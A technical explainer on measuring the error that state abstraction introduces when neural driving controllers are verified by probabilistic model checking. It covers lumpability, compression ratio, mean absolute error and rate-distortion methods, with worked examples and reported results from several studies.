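# Measuring the error that state abstraction introduces when neural controllers are verified

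## Neural controllers, abstract models and how a gap arises between them

State abstraction shrinks a model of a system by treating many of its states as one. Engineers use it to verify neural networks that steer cars or aircraft, because the full system has far more states than a computer can examine. They merge those states into a few hundred or a few thousand groups, build a small model over the groups and prove something about it, for instance that the probability of a collision within a minute stays below some limit. The proof holds for the small model. How well it applies to the real system depends on how much the small model differs from that system, a difference often called the *semantic gap*.

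The *concrete system* is the controller and its environment in full detail. The *abstract model* is the smaller model that engineers verify. Each state of the abstract model is a *cell*, a set of concrete states that the model represents as one state. The *abstraction function* $\phi$ maps each concrete state $s$ to its cell $\phi(s)$.

### The closed loop as a Markov decision process

A neural controller works in a closed loop. At every time step it receives measurements and outputs an action, the environment responds by moving to a new state, and that state determines the next measurements. In lane keeping, the measurements are the car's distance from the centre of the lane and its angle to the lane, and the action is a steering angle. Whether a steering angle of two degrees is safe depends on where the car is and on everything that happens in the loop afterwards, so verification has to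 cover the controller and its environment together.

The usual mathematical description of such a loop is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). It has a set of states $S$ and a set of actions $A$. A transition function gives the probability $P(s,a,s')$ that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function $R(s,a)$ scores each action in each state. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

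A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for acting, with $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability of choosing action $a$ in state $s$. A trained neural controller is a policy. The *value function* of a policy gives the expected total reward from each state when the system follows that policy, and it satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$V^\pi(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s,a,s')\,V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With $\gamma=0.95$, a reward fourteen steps away counts for about half as much as the same reward now. Discounting also means that if every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$ (Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman, 2016, *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*). This limit is 20 for $\gamma=0.95$ and 1,000 for $\gamma=0.999$, so an error of 2 in a value can be serious or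 trivial depending on the discount factor.

Many safety questions concern a probability and no reward at all. The *failure probability* is the probability of reaching an unsafe state, within a time limit or ever. A controller can collect a high average reward and still crash once in a hundred runs. Gross and Spieker (2024), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, make the general point that rewards lack the expressiveness to encode complex safety requirements, and they verify trained policies against probabilities instead. Their method rests on the fact that a fixed policy leaves no choices open. The MDP then becomes a *Markov chain*, a system that moves from state to state purely by chance, with transition probabilities

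$$P_\pi(s,s')=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

In the paper's small worked example, the policy picks the action "up" with probability 0.3, and "up" leads to a neighbouring state with probability 0.2, so the chain moves to that state with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

### Model checking and sound abstraction

Probabilistic model checking computes verified figures, such as a probability of failure, from such a model. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) defines the technique as specifying a property in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time, and using an algorithm to check that property against a model of the system. The earliest work, in the 1980s, targeted randomised algorithms. Engineers have since applied the technique to airbags, pacemakers and satellites, partly because technical standards for safety-critical systems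 set acceptable probabilities of failure, and a model checker can compute a system's probability of failure for comparison.

A widely used tool is PRISM, which takes a model in its own small language and a list of properties. The property `P=? [ F<=60 "crash" ]` stands for the question: what is the probability of reaching a state labelled "crash" within 60 steps? One way to compute the answer for a Markov chain is to work backwards from the crash. Let $p_k(s)$ be the probability of crashing within $k$ steps from state $s$. It equals 1 in every crash state, $p_0$ is 0 everywhere else, and for the remaining states

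$$p_k(s)=\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s,s')\,p_{k-1}(s').$$

Sixty rounds of this sum give the answer for all states at once and account for every run that the model permits, whereas simulation only samples some of them. If the model contains open choices, because the policy is not fixed or the behaviour of other traffic is unknown, the tool can compute the largest or smallest probability over all ways of making them.

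Verification computes one number per state in each round, and the number of states grows quickly. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues, 2026) includes a toy problem in which a taxi moves on a grid, carries a passenger and must not run out of battery. A 3 × 3 grid gives 93 states, a 10 × 10 grid about 8,200 and a 100 × 100 grid about ten million. Gross and Spieker's method doesn't use the network's internals, so it works with networks of any size, but one agent and two moving obstacles on a small grid produced 15,625 states and took 22 minutes to run. The method also needs discrete states and actions. Speed, distance and angle are continuous, so a driving controller has infinitely many states.

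The safest way to merge states is to build a *sound abstraction*, an abstract model that includes every behaviour of the concrete system. Safety proved on a sound abstraction also holds for the real loop, so if no behaviour of the abstraction has a failure probability above one in a thousand, no behaviour of the loop does either. Gross and Spieker report that Bacci and Parker built sound abstractions of neural policies from interval models, whose transition probabilities are ranges that contain the true ones. Gross and Spieker add that these methods scale poorly to networks with many layers and neurons. *DARSY* (2026) presents a tool that learns an interval model from simulator data and returns a certified lower bound on the probability that the system meets its specification.

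Much of the work on reinforcement learning uses a simpler construction, which replaces the behaviours inside a cell with their weighted average. The resulting model is in general not sound. Schmidt and colleagues proved that its value can be higher or lower than that of the concrete system by an arbitrary amount, and the model does not indicate which. Anyone who verifies a controller on an averaged model therefore has to measure the semantic gap separately.

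### Building a weighted-average model

Building the abstract model starts with recorded runs of the controller. Nie, Du and Zhao (2024), in *Spatio-temporal Value Semantics-based Abstraction for Dense Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran each of their driving controllers 1,000 times in simulation, used 80 per cent of the recorded data to build the abstract model and kept the rest to check it. Because the runs are simulated, the concrete system in such work is the simulated car, and any difference between simulator and road adds to the error from the semantic gap.

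The next step is to divide the states into cells. A simple way is to cut the range of each measurement into intervals, so that all states with, say, a following distance between 20 and 21 metres and a closing speed between 0 and 1 metre per second share a cell. Nie and colleagues then cluster these pieces by how similar their rewards and transitions are. Schmidt and colleagues impose two rules on any division. A cell must not mix target states, such as crashes, with other states, because then nobody could tell whether reaching that cell in the abstract model meant a crash. All states in a cell must also have the same available actions, so that a policy for the abstract model can be applied in the concrete one.

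The averaging needs a weight $w(s)\ge 0$ for each concrete state, with the weights in each cell adding up to 1. For cells $C$ and $D$ and an action $a$, the abstract reward and the abstract transition probability are

$$\hat R(C,a)=\sum_{s\in C}w(s)\,R(s,a)$$

$$\hat P(C,a,D)=\sum_{s\in C}w(s)\sum_{s'\in D}P(s,a,s')$$

The inner sum is the probability that state $s$ leads into cell $D$, and the outer sum averages that probability over the members of $C$. Schmidt and colleagues give an example with two merged states, $q$ and $r$. Under the same action, $q$ leads to a third state with probability 0.1 and $r$ never does. With equal weights, the merged cell leads there with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0 = 0.05, which is wrong for both $q$ and $r$.

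Continuous actions need merging too. The acceleration of a car in Nie and colleagues' experiments lies between −8 and 3 metres per second squared, and they cut that range into intervals as well. An abstract action $\hat a$ is then a set of concrete actions, each with a weight $v(a)$, and these weights again add up to 1:

$$\hat P(C,\hat a,D)=\sum_{s\in C}\sum_{a\in\hat a}w(s)\,v(a)\sum_{s'\in D}P(s,a,s')$$

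The reward formula changes in the same way.

In practice, nobody knows the true $P$ of a neural controller in traffic, so engineers estimate the abstract probabilities by counting. If the system took action $a$ in cell $C$ $N(C,a)$ times during the runs, and landed in cell $D$ on $N(C,a,D)$ of those occasions, the estimate is $N(C,a,D)/N(C,a)$. Engineers then write the cells, probabilities and rewards in the language of a model checker, label the cells that count as crashes, and specify the property to check.

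### Where error enters

The error arises because the cell contains states that behave differently, as the example of $q$ and $r$ shows. If one state leads to a crash with probability 0.1 and its neighbour never does, any single probability assigned to both is wrong for at least one of them. Finer cells reduce the difference but make the model larger. They do not always remove it, because a small change in a neural network's input can switch its output from "keep going" to "brake", and the line where the switch occurs may not follow any interval boundary.

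When states that behave differently share a cell, the result depends on the weights, which the formulas do not specify. Vereecken, Dickens and Russo (2026), in *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that one MDP and one abstraction function therefore yield a range of abstract models. With equal weights, the cell containing $q$ and $r$ gives 0.05. If nine tenths of the system's visits to the cell are to $q$, weights that match the visits give 0.09. Other weights can give any value from 0 to 0.1.

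Michel and Siegle (2024) say in *Formal Error Bounds for the State Space Reduction of Markov Chains* that the weight of a state should approximate the probability that the system is in that state, given that it is in the cell. This probability generally changes with time, but the weights are constant. For example, a car in a given cell may be more likely to be in the harmless part just after its run starts and in the dangerous part a minute later, so no fixed set of weights fits both times.

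Counting transitions sets the weights implicitly. Starre, Loog and Oliehoek (2022), in *An Analysis of Abstracted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show that the counts estimate an average that weights each state by its share of the visits, so the weights depend on the policy that produced the data. Nie and colleagues collected their data with controllers that had an added incentive to explore, which helps to reach unusual states but can give those states different weights than they would have in ordinary driving.

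Too few samples add another error, since a frequency from twenty visits can be far from the true probability. The standard remedy is a concentration inequality such as Hoeffding's, which limits the chance that an average of independent samples is far from its expected value. Nie and colleagues use it for their transition probabilities. However, merging states can make the samples dependent. Starre and colleagues construct a system in which cell $A$ contains two states, and the system moves from $A$ to $B$ or $C$ and then returns to $A$. The probability of moving to $B$ is 0.6 from the first state and 0.4 from the second. The system starts in the first state, returns to it after visiting $B$, and returns to the second state after visiting $C$. The second exit therefore leads to $B$ with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the samples were independent, the probability of seeing $B$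 twice would be 0.6 × 0.52 = 0.312, but it is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

Starre and colleagues use the Azuma–Hoeffding inequality, which applies to weakly dependent samples, to prove that the counts approach the visit-weighted average. Their bound shrinks more slowly than the one for independent samples and needs roughly four times as many visits for the same assurance. More data bring the estimate closer to the average over the cell but do not reduce the distance between that average and the individual states.

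Some states never appear in the runs. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a chain of three states in which a learning algorithm called R-Max, working on merged states, stops sampling after a set number of visits and ends up with a model that gives probability zero to reaching the goal. With the true probabilities, the same merging would have reduced value by only a limited amount. For safety, the worrying case is one where the missing outcome is a crash. Suppose a crash occurs once in a thousand runs. The chance that 800 runs contain none is $0.999^{800}$, or about 45 per cent. If they contain none, the model checker will report a failure probability of exactly zero, the same result it would give if a crash were impossible.

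Merging actions causes error in a less obvious way. The formula multiplies $w(s)$ by $v(a)$, which treats the action within the interval as independent of the state within the cell, but a sensible controller chooses its action based on the state. For example, a cell might contain a "near" and a "far" state, and the abstract action "brake" might cover soft and hard braking. If the controller brakes hard when near and softly when far, equal weights still give a quarter of the total to soft braking when near and another quarter to hard braking when far, though the controller does neither. The abstract model may therefore look more or less dangerous than the real car. Finer action intervals help up to a point, but Nie and colleagues warn that very fine ones amplify jitter in the data.

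The last kind of error arises when transitions between abstract states depend on earlier actions. Vereecken and colleagues describe a system with five states in which action $a$ leads from the start to state 2a and action $b$ leads to state 2b. Action $a$ then leads from 2a to state 3 and from 2b to state 4. If 2a and 2b are merged into one cell, the probability that action $a$ leads from that cell to state 3 is 1 when the previous action was $a$ and 0 when it was $b$. The merged system therefore depends on the past, even though the concrete system is deterministic and satisfies the Markov assumption. A model that averages over 2a and 2b with equal weights would set the probability to 0.5, although it is always 0 or 1 on an actual run.

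Something similar happens in driving if the cells record the distance to the car ahead but not the closing speed. Two successive distances reveal the speed, so the previous cell helps predict the next one, but a model checker that treats the abstract model as Markov discards this information. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) states that merging leaves the state only partly observable, and that a correct account would replace the fixed weights with a belief about the concrete state based on the entire history. Such a belief would undo much of the simplification. The paper also shows that an abstraction can preserve the Markov property if it is trained to do so.

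### When merging costs nothing

There is a condition under which all the errors of merging states vanish. For Markov chains it is called *lumpability*, and it goes back to the mathematicians John Kemeny and J. Laurie Snell. The version for systems with actions is *probabilistic bisimulation*. It requires that for any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same cell, every action $a$ and every cell $D$,

$$\sum_{s'\in D}P(s,a,s')=\sum_{s'\in D}P(t,a,s').$$

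All states in a cell must have the same probability of moving into every other cell, though they may land on different states there. If the question concerns value, their rewards $R(s,a)$ must also agree.

This suffices because if the inner sum in the formula for $\hat P$ has the same value for every member of the cell, any weighted average of it has that value too. History also becomes irrelevant, since it could only help identify which member of the cell the system occupies, and that no longer matters for the next move. Lumpability does not remove sampling error, because the common probability must still be estimated from data unless it is already known.

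Whether the condition holds can depend on the question being asked. In the taxi problem, the car moves and drains its battery in the same way with or without a passenger, so merging the two cases loses no information relevant to whether the battery will run out. But if delivering the passenger earns a reward, the same merger removes information needed to compute the value function.

Lumpability is sufficient for an averaged model to be exact, but it is stricter than necessary, as Michel and Siegle point out. The model can also be exact when a cell groups unlike states, if its weights happen to equal the true conditional probabilities at every step. This exactness is fragile because it applies to the overall distribution from a particular starting point and does not guarantee accuracy for each state in a cell.

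Real controllers seldom meet either condition. Abel and colleagues observe that often no two situations are identical, so exact merging can combine few or no states. They propose approximate merging, which combines states that are nearly alike. In the version Starre and colleagues use, states in the same cell may differ by at most $\eta_R$ in reward and by at most $\eta_T$ in their probability of moving to any given cell. Setting both tolerances to zero gives the exact condition. Larger tolerances make the model smaller but introduce some error.

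### A cell of ten states

We can use a small invented system to compare the measures of that error. The controller is fixed, and one cell holds ten concrete states, $s_1$ to $s_{10}$. From the first nine, the next step always leads to the goal. State $s_{10}$ is a blind spot, such as a position from which the sensors miss an obstacle. From there, the next step leads to a crash with probability 0.5 and otherwise to the goal. The goal and the crash are single states, each in its own cell, and the system stays in whichever one it reaches.

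| Concrete state | Cell | Next step: goal | Next step: crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ to $s_9$ | ten-state cell | 1 | 0 |
| $s_{10}$ (blind spot) | ten-state cell | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| goal | goal | 1 | 0 |
| crash | crash | 0 | 1 |

That makes 12 concrete states and 3 abstract ones. The division satisfies both of Schmidt and colleagues' rules, since the crash has its own cell and the fixed controller allows only one action in each state. It is not lumpable, because the chance of moving to the crash cell is 0 for nine members of the ten-state cell and 0.5 for the tenth.

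## Compression ratio and mean absolute error

The ten-state example has 12 concrete states and 3 abstract ones, so its *compression ratio*, the number of abstract states divided by the number of concrete states, is 25 per cent. A smaller ratio means more compression. The ratio measures only size, and Nie and colleagues pair it with a measure of accuracy, the *mean absolute error* (MAE). This is the average size of the difference between the abstract model's predictions and the true values. For an abstract model with cells $C_1,\dots,C_n$,

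$$\mathrm{CR}=\frac{|\hat S|}{|S|}\qquad\qquad \mathrm{MAE}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname*{mean}_{s\in C_i}\big|\hat y(C_i)-y(s)\big|$$

Here $|\hat S|$ and $|S|$ are the numbers of abstract and concrete states, $\hat y(C_i)$ is the prediction for a cell, and $y(s)$ is the true value for a state in that cell. The formula averages first over the states in each cell and then over the cells. The paper writes the inner average only as "MEAN", and an average over the cell's states is the most natural reading. The predicted quantity can be any number assigned to a state, such as a value, a reward or a probability of crashing, and the MAE has the same units as that quantity.

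### The measures on the ten-state cell

Suppose the predicted quantity is the probability that the next step leads to a crash. With equal weights, the abstract model assigns 0.05 to every state in the ten-state cell. That is 0.05 too high for the nine harmless states and 0.45 too low for the blind spot, so the average error within the cell is (9 × 0.05 + 0.45)/10 = 0.09. The goal and the crash each have their own cell, so their error is zero. Averaging over the three cells gives an MAE of 0.09/3 = 0.03. Averaging over the 12 concrete states instead gives 0.9/12 = 0.075.

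A real blind spot would probably account for fewer than one visit in ten. If its share of the visits to the cell is $w$, weighting the states by their visits gives an abstract crash probability of $w/2$. The error is then $w/2$ for each harmless state and $(1-w)/2$ for the blind spot, and the visit-weighted average of these errors is $w(1-w)$.

| Blind spot's share of visits | Abstract crash probability | Visit-weighted MAE in the cell | Error at the blind spot |
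|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 1% | 0.005 | 0.0099 | 0.495 |
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.000999 | 0.4995 |

As the blind spot gets rarer, the MAE falls towards zero while the largest error rises towards 0.5. For example, if 1 per cent of visits to the cell are to the blind spot, 0.5 per cent of all visits end in a crash, as the abstract model predicts. But a car in the blind spot crashes half the time, a hundred times as often as the model predicts.

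Giving the blind spot its own cell raises the compression ratio to 4/12, or 33 per cent, and removes all the error, because the nine remaining states behave alike. If an engineer instead splits the ten states in half, with $s_1$ to $s_5$ in one cell and $s_6$ to $s_{10}$ in another, the ratio is again 33 per cent, but some error remains. The first cell has none, while the second has an abstract crash probability of 0.1 and an average error of 0.16 with equal weights. The MAE over the four cells is therefore 0.04, up from 0.03 before the split. Yet the average error over concrete states has fallen from 0.075 to 0.067, and the error at the blind spot has fallen from 0.45 to 0.40. The MAE rises even though the model has improved, because the inaccurate cell is now one of four cells and has a larger average error than the old one.

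### Three driving tasks

Nie and colleagues calculated both measures for controllers in three simulated tasks. The lane-keeping controller steers the car towards the centre of its lane. The cruise controller sets the acceleration to maintain a chosen speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. The intersection controller takes the car left, right or straight on through traffic. All three are small neural networks with two layers of 128 neurons.

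The first stage of the abstraction divides the measurements into intervals and limits how far the values in each may spread around their mean. It reduced 11,858 recorded states to 2,931 for cruise control, 14,124 to 3,804 for lane keeping and 20,110 to 4,622 for the intersection, leaving about a quarter of the states in each case. The paper gives 10 to 30 per cent as a reasonable range for the compression ratio but lists a target of 0.5 per cent among its settings, far below the ratio of any of its models.

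For the second stage, which clusters these pieces, the study compares three ways of measuring how similar two states are. The *Euclidean* metric is the straight-line distance between their measurements and ignores what happens next. The *multi-step* metric, from earlier work by Guo and colleagues, compares rewards and transition probabilities over sequences of actions. Nie and colleagues' own *spatio-temporal value* metric compares the rewards and transitions of two states $s$ and $t$ under each abstract action $\hat a$ that both allow, and takes the largest difference:

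$$d(s,t)=\max_{\hat a}\Big\{c_R\,\big|R(s,\hat a)-R(t,\hat a)\big|+c_P\,d_P\big(P(\cdot\mid s,\hat a),P(\cdot\mid t,\hat a)\big)\Big\}+\text{penalties}$$

The constants $c_R$ and $c_P$ set the importance of rewards and transitions, and $d_P$ is a distance between probability distributions. A large penalty separates states that allow different actions.

Such a metric could limit the error directly. The paper defines an $(\varepsilon,d)$-abstraction as one in which any two states in the same cell are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, which is close to the approximate merging that Abel and colleagues proposed. However, the clustering algorithm never enforces this condition. It fixes the number of clusters in advance and places their centres at random, then repeatedly assigns each piece to the nearest centre and moves each centre to the mean of its members until nothing changes. A piece joins its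 nearest cluster however far away it is, so the threshold that the finished models satisfy is unknown. The printed definition of the metric also contains a second large penalty, for any two states that are not identical. Taken literally, it would put any two different states further apart than a small $\varepsilon$, which would rule out merging.

Four standard methods (elbow, silhouette, gap statistic and canopy) each determined a number of clusters, which produced four models for each task and metric. The table gives the range over these four models.

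| Task | Metric | Cells | Compression ratio | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Euclidean | 1,765–2,210 | 14.9–18.6% | 168.0–199.8 |
| | Multi-step | 1,200–1,930 | 10.1–16.3% | 84.0–109.6 |
| | Spatio-temporal | 1,200–1,930 | 10.1–16.3% | 43.4–48.2 |
| Lane keeping | Euclidean | 2,400–2,995 | 17.0–21.2% | 19.1–51.3 |
| | Multi-step | 1,530–2,572 | 10.8–18.2% | 19.5–37.2 |
| | Spatio-temporal | 1,530–2,572 | 10.8–18.2% | 11.7–16.5 |
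| Intersection | Euclidean | 3,200–4,534 | 15.9–22.5% | 109.2–113.2 |
| | Multi-step | 2,100–3,492 | 10.4–17.4% | 103.9–108.2 |
| | Spatio-temporal | 2,100–3,492 | 10.4–17.4% | 76.3–78.4 |

The multi-step and spatio-temporal models have the same number of cells in each of the twelve comparisons, so the difference in their MAE comes from the metric. The spatio-temporal metric always has a lower MAE than the multi-step metric, by about half in cruise control and a quarter at the intersection. It also always has a lower MAE than the Euclidean metric, with fewer cells. This is good evidence that grouping states by what happens next works better than grouping them by where the car is.

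The effect of model size is less clear. The second stage certainly reduces accuracy. At the intersection, the MAE was about 22 with the 4,622 cells of the first stage and between 76 and 78 after clustering with the spatio-temporal metric. Among the clustered models, though, the MAE rose slightly with the number of cells, from 76.3 with 2,100 cells to 77.0 with 2,300, 77.1 with 2,760 and 78.4 with 3,492. Averaging over cells may partly explain this, since it can penalise a finer division, as happened when the ten-state cell was cut in half. The random starting positions of the cluster centres may also contribute.

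### Comparing abstract predictions with real values

A lower MAE helps verification only if it makes the model checker's results more accurate. Nie and colleagues tested this by writing the abstract models in PRISM's language and comparing PRISM's results with "real values" for the same quantities. They don't explain how they obtained the real values, which have statistical uncertainty if they come from a limited number of runs. The PRISM results are the smallest expected total reward and the largest probability of each event over all ways of choosing actions in the abstract model. The time limit is 60 steps at the intersection and 51 steps in the other tasks.

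| Task and quantity | Real value | Euclidean | Multi-step | Spatio-temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping: reward | 48.50 | 44.43 | 44.72 | 46.92 |
| Lane keeping: leaves lane | 0% | 0.13% | 0.13% | 0.10% |
| Cruise control: reward | 59.94 | 57.53 | 55.98 | 60.33 |
| Cruise control: leaves lane | 0% | 0.70% | 1.00% | 0.01% |
| Cruise control: crashes | 0% | 0.06% | 0.06% | 0.19% |
| Intersection: reward | 9.36 | 8.38 | 8.99 | 9.38 |
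| Intersection: crashes | 20.80% | 18.73% | 17.33% | 19.35% |
| Intersection: reaches destination | 4.60% | 0.17% | 3.25% | 4.50% |

The spatio-temporal model comes closest to the real value in seven of the eight rows, so the metric with the lowest MAE is usually also the best for model checking. The exception is the probability of a crash in cruise control, where the spatio-temporal model is wrong by 0.19 percentage points and the other two by 0.06. The difference is small, and all three errors are on the cautious side, but an engineer who chose the model by its MAE would get the largest error in the quantity that matters most for safety.

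MAE is also a poor guide to how models rank on the other two metrics. In cruise control, the Euclidean model's MAE is 1.5 to 2.4 times that of the multi-step model, yet the Euclidean model predicts reward and leaving the lane more accurately. At the intersection, it again has the higher MAE but predicts crashes more accurately. One reason is that MAE averages over all cells, so a large error in an important cell can have little effect on it. In a model with 1,930 cells, a cell whose crash probability is wrong by 0.5 adds only 0.5/1,930, or about 0.0003, to an MAE in crash probability, even if every crash passes through that cell. Another reason is that errors of opposite sign can cancel over a run, as they do for a random visitor to the ten-state cell. Both errors add to the MAE in full, so a model with a large MAE can still predict a total well.

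The intersection results are more worrying because all three abstract models put the largest probability of a collision below the real figure of 20.8 per cent. If the requirement were a collision probability below 20 per cent, all three models would meet it but the controller itself would not. A sound abstraction would give a maximum of at least 20.8 per cent, apart from any statistical error in that figure. The rewards show a similar problem. The smallest expected reward in a sound model should not exceed the real one, but the spatio-temporal model's exceeds it by 0.39 in cruise control and by 0.02 at the intersection.

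We would expect these failures from a weighted-average model, but MAE can't reveal them because it discards the sign of each error. If one model overstates the danger in every state and another understates it by the same amounts, both have the same MAE. Yet understating the danger would put passengers at risk, while overstating it would inconvenience the manufacturer. Reporting the average overestimate and the average underestimate separately would at least distinguish the two models.

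### What the numbers depend on

The compression ratio depends on how many concrete states the engineers recorded. The cruise-control study counts only the 11,858 states in its data. The simulated car has infinitely many possible states, so a ratio taken over all of them would be zero for any finite abstract model. If the engineers ran the same controller for longer, they would record more states and the ratio would fall, even if the cells stayed the same.

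Recording more states can improve both measures. Suppose longer runs add 90 harmless states to the ten-state cell, giving it 99 harmless states and one blind spot. The ratio falls from 25 per cent to 3/102, or about 3 per cent, and with equal weights the average error in the cell falls from 0.09 to 0.0099. The car is still just as likely to crash from the blind spot. The number of cells is usually more informative than the ratio because, together with the number of actions and transitions, it determines how much work the model checker has to do.

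The MAE depends on the scale of the predicted quantity. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies an MAE in value by ten, even though the controller drives the same way. Changing the discount factor has a similar effect. Lane keeping and the intersection task use different reward formulas and discount factors (0.95 and 0.98), so their MAEs of 12 and 77 do not show that the lane-keeping model is more accurate.

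The 2024 study doesn't give the MAE's units or state which output it compares, so it is hard to tell what the MAE measures. The cruise-control reward is 0.05 times the speed at each step. A real total reward of 59.94 over 51 steps means an average of 1.175 per step, or a speed of about 23.5 metres per second (if the speed is in those units). With a discount factor of 0.95, the value of driving at that speed for ever is 1.175 × 20 = 23.5. The best MAE for cruise control is 43.4, nearly twice that value, but the total reward that PRISM computed was wrong by only 0.39. The MAE must therefore refer to some other quantity or scale, unless very large errors in individual cells cancel.

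The lane-keeping figures have a similar difficulty. The paper prints the reward as $1-d_t^2-\cos^2\theta_t$, where $d_t$ is the distance from the lane centre and $\theta_t$ is the angle to the lane. A perfectly centred and aligned car would earn 1 − 0 − 1 = 0 per step, but the reported real total of 48.50 over 51 steps is close to 1 per step. Either the printed formula contains a mistake or the angle has a different meaning. Readers can still use the MAE figures to compare metrics within a task, but not to set an acceptable level of error for another system.

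A ratio of errors to values would remove the scale. Another option is to compare transition probabilities, which have a fixed scale already. *Composing Reinforcement Learning Policies, with Formal Guarantees* (2024) defines the quality of an abstract model by the difference between its value and the concrete value under the same policy, and notes that computing the concrete value is intractable. It therefore measures a local error in the transitions and derives a limit on the difference in value from it. The local error uses the *total variation distance* between two distributions $P$ and $P'$ over the cells,

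$$D(P,P')=\tfrac12\sum_{C}\big|P(C)-P'(C)\big|,$$

which is 0 if they agree and 1 if they have no outcome in common. In the ten-state cell with equal weights, the abstract model gives 0.95 for the goal and 0.05 for a crash, whereas the blind spot has 0.5 for each. The distance is ½(0.45 + 0.45) = 0.45, the same as the error in the crash probability, and no choice of rewards affects it.

Weights are the remaining choice, and the ten-state cell showed how much they matter. The formula in the driving study gives every cell the same weight, whether the car passes through it on every run or has been there twice. Mustakim and Lehnert (2026), in *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, weight errors by visits instead. Their weight for a state is the discounted frequency with which the system visits it from a given distribution of starting states,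 so early visits count for more than late ones. They prove that if the visit-weighted errors are at most $\varepsilon_r$ for rewards and $\varepsilon_p$ for transition probabilities, then the average error in value over the starting states is at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\Big(\varepsilon_r+\frac{\gamma}{2}V_{\max}\,\varepsilon_p\Big),$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible value. With rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.95, exact rewards and $\varepsilon_p=0.02$, the limit is 3.8 on a scale that runs to 20.

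This result gives an average error a definite meaning, which the MAE in the driving study lacks. But the result applies only to the average over the chosen starting states and one policy. Mustakim and Lehnert point out that their approach permits large errors in states the system rarely visits. If the car starts from other positions, or the engineers retrain the controller, the car may visit each state more or less often, and the old weighted error no longer applies.

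An average can limit the largest error only if every state has some weight. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) proves that, for a finite number of states, the largest error is at most the average error divided by the smallest weight. For the ten-state cell with equal weights, this gives 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, twice the actual maximum of 0.45. When the blind spot gets 1 per cent of the visits, it gives 0.0099/0.01 = 0.99, again twice the actual maximum in that case. With 1,200 equally weighted cells, the error in one cell can be up to 1,200 times the MAE. A state that never appears in the data has zero weight, so the average sets no limit on its error. Limits that hold for every state need the worst-case methods of the next section.

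### Trading size against error

Engineers want a small model and a small error, and *rate-distortion theory*, a branch of information theory, offers a systematic way to balance them. The theory, which Claude Shannon published in 1959, concerns the fewest bits needed to describe something when the description may be wrong by a certain average amount, called the *distortion*. Dilip Arumugam and Benjamin Van Roy applied it to abstract models in *Deciding What to Model* (2022), where distortion is the fidelity lost by using a compressed abstract MDP in place of the true one. They observe that a model that must use abstract states cannot copy the true model exactly. A designer who fixes the cells in advance may therefore be unable to reach zero distortion, however much data there is.

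Rosas measures size by *mutual information*, the number of bits that the abstract state reveals about the concrete state. If cells don't overlap and visits spread evenly over $n$ of them, this is $\log_2 n$ bits. If almost all visits fall in one cell, it is close to zero even if there are thousands of others. Actions have a corresponding term. To measure error, the method picks a representative state and action for each abstract pair and compares the originals with it:

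$$d\big((s,a),(u,b)\big)=|R(s,a)-R(u,b)|+\gamma\,W\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid u,b)\big)$$

$W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. In the experiments the distance between next states comes from the same formula, so $d$ takes account of what happens many steps later as well as at the next step. The method then looks for the abstraction that minimises

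$$I_{\text{states}}+\lambda\,I_{\text{actions}}+\beta\,\bar\Delta,$$

where $I_{\text{states}}$ and $I_{\text{actions}}$ are the bits kept about states and actions, $\bar\Delta$ is the average distortion, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the relative importance of the terms. A small $\beta$ makes error cheap and leads to a coarse model. Increasing $\beta$ produces a series of finer models, each with the smallest distortion for the information it keeps. The method also permits soft cells, in which a state belongs to several cells with different probabilities.

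Rosas tested the method on small problems with known transition probabilities. The table lists the fraction of state-action pairs that three kinds of abstraction keep. An MDP homomorphism is an exact abstraction that can also match different actions that have the same role, such as moving left in one room and moving right in its mirror image.

| Problem | State-action pairs | Exact state merging | MDP homomorphism | Rate-distortion |
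|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation through four rooms | 1,664 | 1.0 | 0.952 | 0.318 |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.159 |
| Key and locked door | 1,165 | 1.0 | 0.201 | 0.133 |

Exact merging of states gave no compression in any of the problems. The rate-distortion models kept between 13 and 32 per cent of the information, and their policies were still optimal. These percentages are measured in bits, so they are not comparable with ratios that count cells. In the four-room problem most of the compression came from the states. In the taxi problem it came mainly from the actions, because picking up and dropping off a passenger matter only in a few places.

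Finding an optimal policy is easier than predicting what it will do. An abstract model can misjudge the value of every action by the same amount and still rank the actions correctly. Rosas explains that the method compresses more than exact merging because it allows errors that may not affect the optimal policy. A model checker must calculate the probability of a crash accurately, so the small models in the table might be unsuitable for verification even though they are good enough for control.

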